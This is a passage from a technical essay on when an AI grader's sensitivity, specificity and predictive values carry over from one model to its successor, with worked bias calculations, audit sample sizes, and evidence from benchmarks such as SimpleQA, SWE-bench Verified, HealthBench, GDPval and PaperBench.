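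where N is the number of tasks that both models attempted, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of right and wrong outputs in the calibration set. With 10,000 tasks and unrelated verdicts on the two models, the standard error is 1.1 points. The evaluator would report a gain of 18 to 22 points when the true gain is 5. Grading more outputs would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Fiedler also measured how often such intervals miss the true gap, using simulations of two models five points apart. The grader's sensitivity equalled its specificity on each model. In one set, Fiedler varied the overall level of J but kept it 0.05 higher on the better model. The intervals from shared error rates contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate J, and even less often as J fell. When J differed by 0.3, the shared correction gave a worse estimate than the raw pass rates did, and its intervals contained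 the true gap less often.

The bias formula shows why a difference of 0.05 in J, or 2.5 points in each error rate, is enough. If the better model is right 80% of the time, the bias is 0.015/J. That is about 2 points when J is 0.80, but 5 points when J is 0.30, which is as large as the true gap. Real graders could produce more bias than the simulated ones, because Fiedler always moved sensitivity and specificity in the same direction. If each moved 2.5 points in opposite directions, the bias would be 8 points at a J of 0.30, even though J would stay the same.

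Intervals can also be too narrow because evaluators treat the correction as exact. Landesberg and Narayan found that 95% intervals based on raw grader scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs. After they corrected the scores using a labelled sample, intervals that ignored the sampling error in the correction contained the true value only 15–52% of the time. Refitting the correction on thousands of resampled data sets raised this to about 95%. But they left the deliberately unhelpful configuration out of these figures, so the 95% applies only to configurations where the correction was roughly right, because resampling old labels can't account for a change that isn't in them.

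### Reporting a range

Evaluators who can't justify constant error rates can still report the range that looser limits allow. The earlier range of 0.71 to 0.88 assumed a specificity of at least 0.70. Suppose specificity could be as low as 0.60, with sensitivity still between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity at most 0.90. The estimate is highest when the grader is strictest and lowest when it is most lenient:

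highest: (0.76 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.66/0.75 = 0.88
lowest: (0.76 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.36/0.55 = 0.65

The successor is therefore between 5 and 28 points better than its predecessor. We can still conclude that its accuracy is above 0.60, but we can't give a specific figure for the gain. Sampling error in a pass rate from 10,000 outputs widens the range for its accuracy only slightly, to between 0.64 and 0.89.

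The same arithmetic shows how far specificity would have to fall to overturn the conclusion. If sensitivity is still 0.90, the successor would be no better than the predecessor if specificity fell below 0.45. If sensitivity has risen to 0.95, the threshold is about 0.53. Both would be large drops from 0.80, but they can't be ruled out, because METR's counts for coding tasks implied a specificity of 0.43 to 0.50 on a much newer model.

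The bias formula implies that if neither error rate has changed by more than d, the pass rate can shift by at most d as a result. So a rise of more than d reflects a real improvement, as long as the grader was better than chance on the predecessor. Here the pass rate rose by 14 points, so the successor is better unless sensitivity or specificity has changed by at least that much. A rise of two points would support almost no conclusion, however many outputs the grader had marked.

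The limits need evidence. Evaluators can draw on the spread of error rates across earlier models, but a few models give too narrow a spread. If evaluators have measured the grader's sensitivity on five models and the successor is another model of the same kind, there is a one in three chance that sensitivity on the successor will be higher or lower than on all five. With a successor built using a new training method, sensitivity could easily fall further outside that range.

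Vossler and colleagues replace fixed limits with a probability distribution. In their Bayesian model, a setting called ω controls how far the grades may depart from what constant error rates would produce, and 0 allows no departure. They tested it on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems graded on three levels, where language models with access to reference solutions supplied the "true" grades. The 95% intervals for the models' ranks contained the true rank 56% of the time with ω at 0, 72% with ω at 1 and 90% with ω at 8. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they contained it 85% of the time with ω at either 0 or 1. Allowing for drift can therefore make the intervals contain the true rank more often, but not always often enough to match the stated 95%. Evaluators also have to choose ω without knowing how much the error rates have changed.

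### What unlabelled outputs can reveal

Some changes in a grader's error rates show up in the grades themselves, before anyone collects new labels. Such evidence can count against an assumption, but *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that it can't confirm one.

The simplest check is whether the corrected accuracy lies between 0 and 1, but it detects only extreme changes in the grader's error rates. For the successor with a true accuracy of 0.65, specificity could fall from 0.80 to 0.10 before the pass rate exceeded 0.90 and the corrected accuracy exceeded 1.

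Graders that give scores allow a stronger check. Suppose a grader gives low, middle or high scores, and it gave middle scores to 20% of the predecessor's right outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. If right and wrong outputs still get each score at the same rates as before, between 20% and 30% of the successor's outputs must get middle scores, whatever its accuracy. A figure of 45% would rule out that assumption. The test by Vaz and colleagues applies this reasoning to the whole distribution of scores.

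The test fails when some of the successor's errors get the same scores as right answers. In the running example, if three in seven of the wrong outputs got the scores that right outputs used to get, and the rest got the scores of old wrong outputs, specificity would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. The successor's score distribution would then be identical to that of a model with an accuracy of 0.80, so it would fit the assumption perfectly even though the estimate was 15 points too high.

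Evaluators can also run a second grader and measure how often the two disagree. Suppose both have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on the predecessor and make independent mistakes. They would disagree on 24% of the predecessor's outputs. If their error rates carried over, they should disagree on 21% of the successor's outputs. If specificity has instead fallen to 0.50 for both and their mistakes are still independent, they will disagree on 29%, which is a clear warning. But if the same three in seven wrong outputs look right to both graders, they will disagree on 21%, as expected. Because different graders often make the same mistakes, the expected level of disagreement is weak evidence that the error rates carried over.

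A further approach is to compare the outputs instead of the grades. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, train a classifier to tell old data from new and use its probabilities to estimate how far apart the two distributions are. They then shuffle the "old" and "new" tags many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Their measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, splits in two ways:

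total shift = shift in outputs + shift in labels given outputs
total shift = shift in labels + shift in outputs given labels.

The shift in labels given outputs is zero under covariate shift, and the shift in outputs given labels is zero under label shift. The method could therefore help evaluators choose between reusing predictive values and reusing error rates, but without labels for the new model, they can estimate only the shift in outputs. The test of covariate shift can also raise too many false alarms unless it uses a good model of how humans label the old and new outputs.

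A shift in outputs is, by itself, weak evidence that the grader's error rates have changed. Two models rarely write alike, so a good classifier will usually find a difference, but it may only be that one model uses more bullet points. Finding no difference is not conclusive either, because the classifier may have used the wrong features, and even identical features don't guarantee the same labels, as Chen and colleagues note in their work on sparse joint shift. The classifier may be more useful for finding the successor's outputs that least resemble the labelled ones, so that people can read some of those first.

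A change in the pass rate is also ambiguous. Lipton and colleagues prove that if label shift holds and the grader is better or worse than chance, the pass rate changes exactly when accuracy does. They use this result to test for a change in accuracy without labels. If label shift fails, the test can miss a decline in accuracy. For example, if sensitivity stays at 0.90 while accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.66, the pass rate stays at 0.62.

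Evaluators can also edit outputs in ways that have a known effect on the correct verdict. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, built software that reformats, paraphrases, lengthens or shortens an answer without changing its meaning, or rewrites it so that it clearly breaks the grading criteria. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Llama 4 model and Claude models as graders on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all four. Layout changes generally reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did, so a grader may become less reliable if the successor formats its answers differently from its predecessor.

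When the researchers edited records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 15 of 16 records that met the criteria but only 11 of 16 that broke them. With so few records, the second result is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 86%. More edited outputs would narrow that range, but planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes, so such tests can't measure the grader's specificity on the successor. They can still show that a grader reacts to layout or length.

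### Auditing with new labels

These checks fail only when wrong outputs look right to every grader. People can expose such errors, if they recognise them, by labelling an audit sample, which is a small random set of the successor's own outputs.

Fiedler calls a difference in J compatible with zero "necessary, but not sufficient" for sharing error rates. Extra leniency, for example, shifts the estimate without changing J. A more direct test is to compare the corrected estimate with the share of right outputs in the audit sample. The difference estimates the bias itself, with both error rates properly weighted.

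Landesberg and Narayan's audit of their score conversion is a test of this kind. It checks whether the average residual (the true label minus the predicted one) is zero. Because they tested four configurations of Llama models, they required a p-value below 0.0125 to flag any one of them, which limits the chance of a false alarm among the four.

Three configurations passed, and only the deliberately unhelpful one failed, with an average residual of −0.31. Landesberg and Narayan recommend not reporting a quality level in such a case. They kept the configuration's ranking because its corrected score of about 0.48 was far below the others' scores of around 0.75.

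This failure was easy to detect, but the same work reports a subtler one that is closer to what developers are likely to meet. When GPT-4o mini graded its own programs, with unit tests used to determine whether they were correct, the average residual was −0.065, so the converted scores made the model look 6.5 points better than it was.

A model can pass the audit even though the conversion is wrong for particular kinds of output. If the conversion overstates long answers by ten points and understates short ones by ten, the average residual is zero when the two are equally common. The estimate for that evaluation is correct, but estimates will be wrong on tasks that call for more long answers. When this matters, Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals within each tenth of the score range, although this check requires more labels.

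### Rejecting a reused correction or refitting it

Afrin and Shihab tested whether an audit could reliably reject a conversion that no longer works. They had thirteen language models grade answers from two small models on eight types of task, including mathematics, summarisation and programming, which gave 1,176 transfers from one type to another. In two of the types, a small language model decided borderline cases that the fixed rules did not settle.

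Their rejection rule takes the difference in accuracy between the old and new tasks and subtracts the part explained by a change in the average converted score, any average error the conversion had on the old task, and a margin for sampling error. If the remainder exceeds a chosen tolerance, evaluators can be confident that the conversion has failed. A remainder below the tolerance does not show that the conversion works.

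The rule raised no false alarms in simulation, but it also detected few failures. With a tolerance of 0.10, it detected none with up to 256 labels and only 13% with 1,024. On the real data, with 16 audit labels per task, it rejected nothing.

Much of this weakness comes from the margin, which has to hold for any distribution and for several conversions at once. By the paper's formula, the margin totals about 0.33 at 1,024 labels per task, so the unexplained difference must reach 0.43 for the rule to reject a conversion. An ordinary significance test would detect smaller failures, though with a less strict guarantee. The result is therefore evidence against this particular rule rather than auditing in general.

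The accuracy gap was also a poor predictor of which conversions would fail. Its correlation with the change in error after conversion was 0.25 for answers from one model, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and 0.09 for answers from the other. For both models, the error of the raw scores on 16 newly labelled answers was a better predictor of the error after conversion.

Refitting the conversion with those 16 labels worked better than using them to decide whether to keep it. The next table shows the change in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so larger falls are better.

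| Formula | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (one adjustable number) | −0.147 | −0.171 |
| Platt scaling (two adjustable numbers) | −0.052 | −0.136 |

The difference for temperature scaling is within the uncertainty, as it is for the share of conversions that did harm. A label-shift correction that used no new labels made the scores worse in 49% of transfers, so its assumption probably didn't hold between these tasks. Reuse also looked riskier with better graders. For four newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose raw scores were more accurate, a Platt conversion from another task did harm in 55% of cases.

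### How many labels an audit needs

Auditing the grader's error rates takes far more labels than auditing the final estimate, because an accurate successor produces few wrong outputs. The next table gives the 95% margins for a successor that is right 80% of the time and a grader with a specificity of 0.80. The last column shows the smallest bias that comparing the old correction with the new labels would detect 80% of the time, allowing for the correction's standard error of 1.6 points in the running example.

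| New labels | Wrong outputs | Margin for specificity | Margin for accuracy | Detectable bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | ±0.25 | ±0.11 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 20 | ±0.18 | ±0.08 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 40 | ±0.12 | ±0.055 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 100 | ±0.08 | ±0.035 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 200 | ±0.055 | ±0.025 | 0.06 |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per model. In the running example, where the correction is 15 points too high, about 70 labels would be enough to detect the error. But a sample of the recommended size would usually miss a bias of five points, which is often as large as the difference between two competing models. Even with unlimited new labels, the smallest detectable bias would be about 4.6 points, because the old calibration set is also a limited sample.

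A successor that passes a small audit may therefore still have a biased score. Evaluators should report the interval for the bias along with the result, since a finding of "no significant difference" on 50 labels may be consistent with a bias of up to about a dozen points in either direction. They should also use the new labels to estimate the successor's accuracy directly, whether it passes or fails.

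## Which condition is plausible for which kind of evaluation

The number of new labels an audit needs depends partly on how far evaluators can trust the old error rates, which varies by type of evaluation. A grader that reads the full record of an AI agent's work can go wrong in many more ways than one that compares a surname with an answer key, and a new model can add others. Benchmark developers' published checks of their graders help to distinguish these cases, although most cover outputs from only one or a few models.

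Strict label shift is implausible for every type of evaluation because two different models almost never satisfy it on a fixed set of tasks. The remaining conditions are conditional-error invariance and covariate shift. Covariate shift can apply either to the text itself or only to the grader's verdict or score.

### Short answers matched to a reference

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with one short answer each. A prompted version of ChatGPT compares each answer with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers did not study this grader formally, but they read 300 graded answers, 100 with each mark, and disagreed with two of the marks.

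This check sampled answers by the grader's mark, so it measures predictive values and not error rates. Suppose both disagreements were wrong answers that the grader had passed, so that 98% of passes were right. The grader's specificity would be 0.998 on a model with a pass rate of 10%, but only 0.93 on a model with a pass rate of 80%. In a separate check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions. The grader failed 56 of the answers, 15 of which were right. If all the answers it passed were right, its sensitivity was 944/959, or 0.98. A person may phrase answers differently from a chatbot, so the sensitivity may be different on a chatbot's answers.

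*VisualNeedle* (2026) provides a more useful check because it covers several models. The benchmark asks 300 questions about small details in large images. Grading starts with a rule-based check for an exact match with the reference answer. If there is none, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the image, question, reference and response and decides whether the answer is right. Human reviewers checked 1,800 responses from six runs and found that this procedure had passed 61 wrong answers and failed 3 right ones.

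The published figures are enough to calculate the grader's error rates for each run and test whether they carry over. In the next table, the predecessor is Doubao-Seed-1.8, a ByteDance model with a true accuracy of 0.287. The grader had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.93 on this model's answers, and 86% of the answers it passed were correct.

| Run | True accuracy | Specificity | Pass rate | Estimate from old error rates | Estimate from old predictive values |
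|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.340 | 0.94 | 0.380 | 0.337 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.430 | 0.93 | 0.470 | 0.433 | 0.404 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.533 | 0.92 | 0.570 | 0.540 | 0.490 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, main run | 0.523 | 0.94 | 0.553 | 0.522 | 0.476 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, extra run | 0.530 | 0.98 | 0.530 | 0.497 | 0.456 |

The old error rates give an estimate within one point of the truth in four of the five runs, including the one by Doubao's direct successor. In the fifth, the estimate is three points too low because the grader happened to make fewer mistakes. The differences in specificity are no larger than chance would produce. The old predictive values give estimates that are too low in all five runs, by up to seven points, because a larger share of passes is correct when the model is more accurate. These results are good evidence for conditional-error invariance in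 this type of evaluation, though they come from one grader and 300 questions.

The reference answer probably explains much of this stability. *Eigen-Agent* (2025) reproduces the official grading prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The prompt gives the grader the correct answer and tells it not to try to solve the problem, so gaps in the grader's own knowledge matter less. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested this by removing parts of the marking scheme. With the full scheme, changing the grader's reasoning effort moved scores by at most 0.006. Removing the official answer as well made the grader unreliable, raised scores and made effort matter again.

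A change in output format can still make validated error rates inaccurate for a new model, especially with rule-based graders. In *Judging the Judges*, nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and people marked the answers. An exact-match rule passed 56% of the answers by the base version of Llama 2 13B, though 73% were right. For the chat version, it passed 0.25%, though 56.5% were right. If the rule passed no wrong answers, its sensitivity dropped from 0.77 to less than 0.01, mainly because the chat version did not give answers in the bare form the rule required. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) also warned its question reviewers that exact matching sometimes marked right answers wrong.

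A language-model grader is less affected by answer format. In the same trivia test, the pass rates GPT-4 Turbo assigned were all within about four points of the human graders' figures. But they ranged from 2.5 points too high for one model to 4.25 points too low for another, so applying the first model's correction for average error to the second would have left the second's pass rate almost seven points too low.

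A grader's specificity can also fall when a model gives more partial answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of those that gave only part of the required answer. If partial answers rose from 10% to 30% of a model's errors, and the rest named the wrong person or thing, specificity would fall from 0.92 to 0.79.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had to revise SimpleQA's grader for *SimpleQA Verified* because newer models give longer answers. They had the grader mark each response ten times and read the responses on which its marks varied most. It often had trouble with extra information, hedging and approximate numbers. For example, it failed an answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers because the reference was 8,282. They rewrote the prompt and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. On the 1,073 questions left at that stage, the new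 ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%. Such a revision changes both the grader and the definition of a right answer, so evaluators can't apply the old error rates to the revised grader.

### When the grader is almost perfect

If a grader makes very few mistakes on both models, the choice between conditions hardly matters. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.99 and its specificity 0.98, and the true accuracies are again 0.60 for the predecessor and 0.80 for the successor. The successor's pass rate is then 0.796. Correcting it with the predecessor's average error gives 0.794, with the predecessor's predictive values 0.789, and with the predecessor's error rates 0.80. With the weaker grader in the running example, the same three corrections gave estimates from 0.70 to 0.80.

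Small changes in the error rates also cause little bias. J is 0.97, so dividing by it in the bias formula, [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0]/J, barely magnifies them. The table shows the bias in percentage points when one rate falls and the other stays the same.

| Successor's true accuracy | Specificity falls by 2 points | Sensitivity falls by 2 points | Specificity falls by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +15.5 |
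| 0.80 | +0.4 | −1.6 | +6.2 |
| 0.95 | +0.1 | −2.0 | +1.5 |

For a model that is right 95% of the time, a large drop in specificity adds only 1.5 points to the measured score. But two leading models on a nearly solved benchmark may differ by less than that, and a two-point drop in sensitivity could hide the difference.

The last column also shows that a near-perfect record on old outputs does not limit how far the rates can fall on new ones. Reusing the rates is safest when the grader is nearly perfect and its task leaves little room for new kinds of mistake, as when it checks a final number or a name against a reference. The record must also include enough cases. To show with 95% confidence that specificity is at least 0.98, evaluators need about 150 wrong outputs with no false passes. SimpleQA's check found two disagreements in 300 answers grouped by the grader's mark, which is encouraging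 but doesn't establish specificity of at least 0.98.

### Code marked by tests

In SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a description of a software fault and the existing code, then writes a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The tests apply the same rules to a patch whichever model wrote it, so constant error rates look plausible at first.

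Developers knew early on that tests can reject good patches. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists overly specific tests among the faults of the original benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems to produce the 500 in the Verified set. In February 2026 the company published a new audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

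- in 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of implementation that the description did not require, such as a function with a particular name;
- in 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned;
- 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. The true number may be higher, since the engineers did not audit the other 362. The audit examined problems rather than a sample of patches, so it doesn't measure the grader's sensitivity, but it does suggest how sensitivity will change as models improve.

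Suppose the tests for the 82 faulty problems reject every correct patch and the other tests make no mistakes. An older model correctly solves 50% of the sound problems and 20% of the faulty ones. Its accuracy is 0.45, its pass rate is 0.42 and the tests' sensitivity is 0.93. A newer model correctly solves 95% of the sound problems and 90% of the faulty ones. Its accuracy is 0.94, but its pass rate is only 0.79 and the tests' sensitivity drops to 0.84, because a larger share of its correct patches are for faulty problems. Estimating the newer model's accuracy with the old error rates gives 0.86, and using the old predictive values gives 0.81. A perfect model would score only 84%. Real tests are not quite so strict, but leading scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit.

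Memorised solutions can push sensitivity back up. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes. A model that saw the original fix in training can write its patch in the form the tests expect. The tests' sensitivity can therefore differ between two equally skilled models because of what was in their training data.

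Evaluators can handle the narrow tests better than the memorisation. A test's strictness is the same for both models because it belongs to the task, so evaluators can drop the faulty problems or give them separate error rates. In the example, dropping them would give both models' exact accuracy on the remaining problems. Conditional-error invariance is much more plausible within the faulty problems, or within the rest, than across the whole benchmark.

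Specificity depends on how evaluators define a correct patch. If a correct patch is one that would be merged, METR's results suggest that specificity fell sharply between an older and a newer Claude model, while the predictive value of a pass stayed about the same. Neither the METR study nor OpenAI's audit measured specificity under a definition that requires only that the code work.

### Long answers marked against a rubric

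A rubric breaks the judgement of a long answer into separate criteria. In HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, the grader reads the conversation, the response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. Doctors who check the grader make the same judgement, but they bring their own clinical knowledge and often disagree.

HealthBench has an unusually large validation set of 29,511 cases. In each case, two to five physicians judged whether a response met one of 34 "consensus" criteria. The original grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 cases. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for met criteria and one for unmet criteria. Each score falls as false passes and false fails increase relative to correct verdicts.

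Like plain agreement, macro-F1 changes with accuracy even when the error rates stay the same. The grader in the running example, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80, has a macro-F1 of 0.85 on a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.69 on one that is right 95% of the time. Evaluators can therefore learn little about a successor from a macro-F1 of 0.709 unless they can also get the underlying counts.

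The validated criteria are also a minority of those used in grading. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria it used were specific to one conversation. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B as its grader, which matched physicians' labels on the consensus criteria slightly better than other physicians did (macro-F1 of 0.698 against 0.672) but was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria. A check on one kind of criterion can therefore miss a difference between graders on another, even when the responses are the same.

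Disagreement among doctors limits what any check can establish. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) puts it at about 22.5% of cases and attributes the grader's modest macro-F1 largely to it. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, reports similar disagreement. Pairs of physicians judging one commercial model's responses agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Adapting criteria to Japanese drugs, guidelines and emergency numbers also changed 17.7% of the grader's verdicts on those criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grader simply marked again. If clinical guidelines change between the evaluations of two models, the old error rates no longer refer to the same standard.

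Some rubrics leave much less room for disagreement. *MKA* (2026) covers professional tasks that require several kinds of material, and human raters gave the same verdict on 99.7% of its criteria. Its grader wrongly passed 2.4% of all criteria and wrongly failed 1.4%, giving a sensitivity of about 0.98 and a specificity of about 0.93. The grader reached this accuracy without the files supplied with each task, which the human raters could see, so the criteria must contain nearly everything needed to apply them. Applying such criteria resembles grading a short answer against a reference, and constant error rates are plausible for the same reasons.

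These conditions are much less plausible when the grader has to follow a long argument. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had language models mark solutions to USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, using a marking scheme and a verified solution. Human judges gave o3-mini's solutions 0.9 points out of 42 on average, while three of the model graders gave them between 11.1 and 19.5. The size of the error varied with the model that wrote the solution. One grader, o4-mini, gave OpenAI models 41.3% more points, and another gave its highest marks to QwQ, probably because simpler attempts were easier for the grader to interpret. A reference solution does not keep the error rates constant across models if there are many other ways to write a proof, or to get one wrong.

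Many rubric graders have less validation evidence, and some were validated on only one model's responses. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) validated its grader on 159 responses, all by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests skills in language teaching, used Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses to 48 tasks. Its best combination of grader and prompt agreed with humans on 91.1% of verdicts, but that figure is somewhat optimistic because the combination was chosen from several using the same data. More importantly, responses from one model cannot show whether error rates differ between models, however many people label them.

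### Preferences between two outputs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. An experimental grader based on GPT-5 made the same comparisons. It had no internet access and could run only Python, so the researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks.

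The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. These rates are close, but neither is high. If there were no ties and the grader erred equally often in both directions, its J would be about 0.31. If the grader then became more lenient towards the successor, with sensitivity five points higher and specificity five points lower, the corrected win rate would shift by 0.05/0.31, or 16 points.

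Such a shift is quite likely. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the least capable models, whose work experts and graders could easily tell from a professional's. As a model approaches professional quality, more comparisons become close, so the grader's error rates should rise. The grader also agreed less with experts about capable OpenAI models, perhaps because of self-preference.

Covariate shift is easier to defend in principle, although Patwardhan and colleagues admit that experts may have recognised some models by their style. In practice, evaluators would have to match long reports by the grader's score. Landesberg and Narayan's conversion from scores to quality carried over between two Llama models, but their labels came from a more expensive language model. For a successor that writes in a new way, collecting new preferences is safest, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend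 expert comparison over their own grader.

### Harmful and refused outputs

Graders of harmful content decide whether a response complies with a dangerous request. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* made the same judgment after seeing the original request and the response, and they counted even unworkable instructions as harmful. Evaluators who care about practical danger would label some of these outputs differently and so measure a different specificity.

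Dev and colleagues found these graders fairly robust on two ordinary test sets of harmful requests, using ten responses to each, normally from GPT-4o mini. On responses to adversarial attacks, however, the harmfulness audit found accuracy close to chance and some differences between models. Error rates measured on ordinary responses are therefore a poor guide to error rates under attack. If the attack also uses a grader to choose its best attempt, both the error rates and the predictive values can change.

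Plain refusals are the easy case because a stock sentence such as "I can't help with that" means the same thing whichever model writes it. Covariate shift on the text itself is therefore plausible, and evaluators can match the sentences directly. They would lose this advantage if a successor model replaced flat refusals with partial answers or advice.

*KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of the factual benchmark SimpleQA, checked the grader on outputs from a newer reasoning model, HCX SEED 14B Think. With the original prompt, the grader matched human experts on only 75.3% of outputs when deciding between "incorrect" and "not attempted", because it labeled too many wrong answers "not attempted". Adding three counter-examples to the prompt raised agreement to 97.6%.

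That mistake does not affect plain accuracy, since neither mark counts as correct, but it does affect accuracy among attempted questions. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly and 50% wrongly, and declines the rest. Its accuracy on attempted questions is 30/80, or 38%. If the grader counts a quarter of the wrong answers as refusals, the figure becomes 44%. Models also differ widely in how often they decline. In tests by Haas and colleagues, GPT-5 attempted 95% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 36%. Evaluators should therefore validate the refusal mark separately if their score depends on it.

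### Long agent transcripts

An agent may take hundreds of steps and leave behind files, logs and a final report, but the grader often sees only part of this. *PaperBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, with 8,316 requirements in total. For each requirement, the grader receives the paper, the rubric and, when the submission is too long, the ten files it ranked as most relevant. The grader can then miss evidence in the other files, and a new model that organises its work differently may make this more or less common.

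The researchers checked the grader against human marks for partial reproductions of five papers. These reproductions were written from scratch or adapted from the original authors' code, and apparently were not taken from the agents' own runs. With o3-mini as the grader, accuracy, precision and recall were all 0.83. The benchmark's results suggest that the difference between the test reproductions and the agents' work matters. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.83, the grader would wrongly pass 17% of the requirements for an agent that met none. Five of the six agents scored below 17%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would put OpenAI's o1, which scored 13.2%, at −6%. The comparison is rough because the scores weight some requirements more than others, and submissions with no script to run the experiments automatically get zero on two of the three types of requirement. Even so, one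 pair of error rates can hardly describe both the test reproductions and the agents' often incomplete work.

A small average error doesn't justify carrying a grader's correction over to a new agent, because the grader may be too generous to one configuration and too harsh to another. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), three experts and a grader rated records of an agent's work, and the experts did not know which model or configuration had produced each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grader's ratings averaged only 0.01 higher than the experts', although the two differed by 0.20 on a typical record. The grader agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. But the average covers all the configurations together, so errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

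Other checks are less encouraging. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), in which agents try to replicate social-science studies, compared two graders with human ratings of 128 replication steps. The correlation with human ratings was 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for GPT-5, and the correlation between the two graders was only 0.40. These correlations do not give error rates, but they are low enough that the error rates could be high.

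Artificial faults are not an adequate substitute for real ones. When Dev and colleagues edited 16 agent records to break the marking criteria, three of the four graders caught 14 of them. But people first had to correct the edits in 14 of the 16 records, which suggests that realistic faults are hard to produce automatically.

Checking a whole PaperBench submission takes an expert tens of hours, but PaperBench designed each requirement so that someone who knows the paper being replicated could check it in under 15 minutes. An audit of 100 randomly chosen requirements would therefore take up to 25 hours. Evaluators should spread the requirements over many submissions, because verdicts on the same submission tend to be right or wrong together.

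### The features that favour each condition

A fixed reference answer makes constant error rates more plausible because the grader has less need to solve the problem itself. Without one, the grader's mistakes depend on which questions are hard for it, and a better model answers a different set of questions correctly. A narrow output format helps too, because a correct answer can take fewer forms. It also makes exact repeats common enough for the covariate shift condition on the text to be useful.

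A grader's specificity is more likely to stay constant when the new model makes the same kinds of errors as its predecessor. Evaluators can best judge whether it does when only a few kinds of error are possible, such as a wrong name or a partial answer. They have much less basis for judging this with proofs or agent records, where a stronger model can fail in ways that no earlier model did.

If developers used the grader to select or train the successor, constant error rates are implausible for any type of output, even a short answer. Selection can preserve predictive values, as the example of choosing among four answers showed, but training may not. Human labels also have to measure what evaluators care about. If people cannot reliably check an output, labels from the same procedure, whether old or new, will not give the true accuracy.

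The next table applies these points to successors that developers did not select or train with the grader. "Data" means at least one study bears directly on the entry, and "argument" means the entry rests on reasoning about the task.

| Type of evaluation | Same sensitivity and specificity | Same predictive values or score conversion | Same human verdict on identical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers with a reference | Plausible (data) | Wrong when accuracy changes (data) | Usable for exact matches (argument) |
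| Code marked by tests | Fails for the whole benchmark (data); plausible within groups of tasks (argument) | Closer than error rates for mergeable code (data, one study) | Rarely usable (argument) |
| Long answers with a rubric | Plausible for narrow criteria (argument); poor for proofs (data) | Doubtful (argument) | Not usable (argument) |
| Preferences between outputs | Poor (data) | Held for similar models (data, labels from a model) | Not usable (argument) |
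| Harmful or refused outputs | Doubtful (data, modest) | Poor when an attack selects with a grader (data) | Usable for stock refusals (argument) |
| Long agent transcripts | Doubtful (argument) | Doubtful (argument) | Not usable (argument) |

### Using two conditions together

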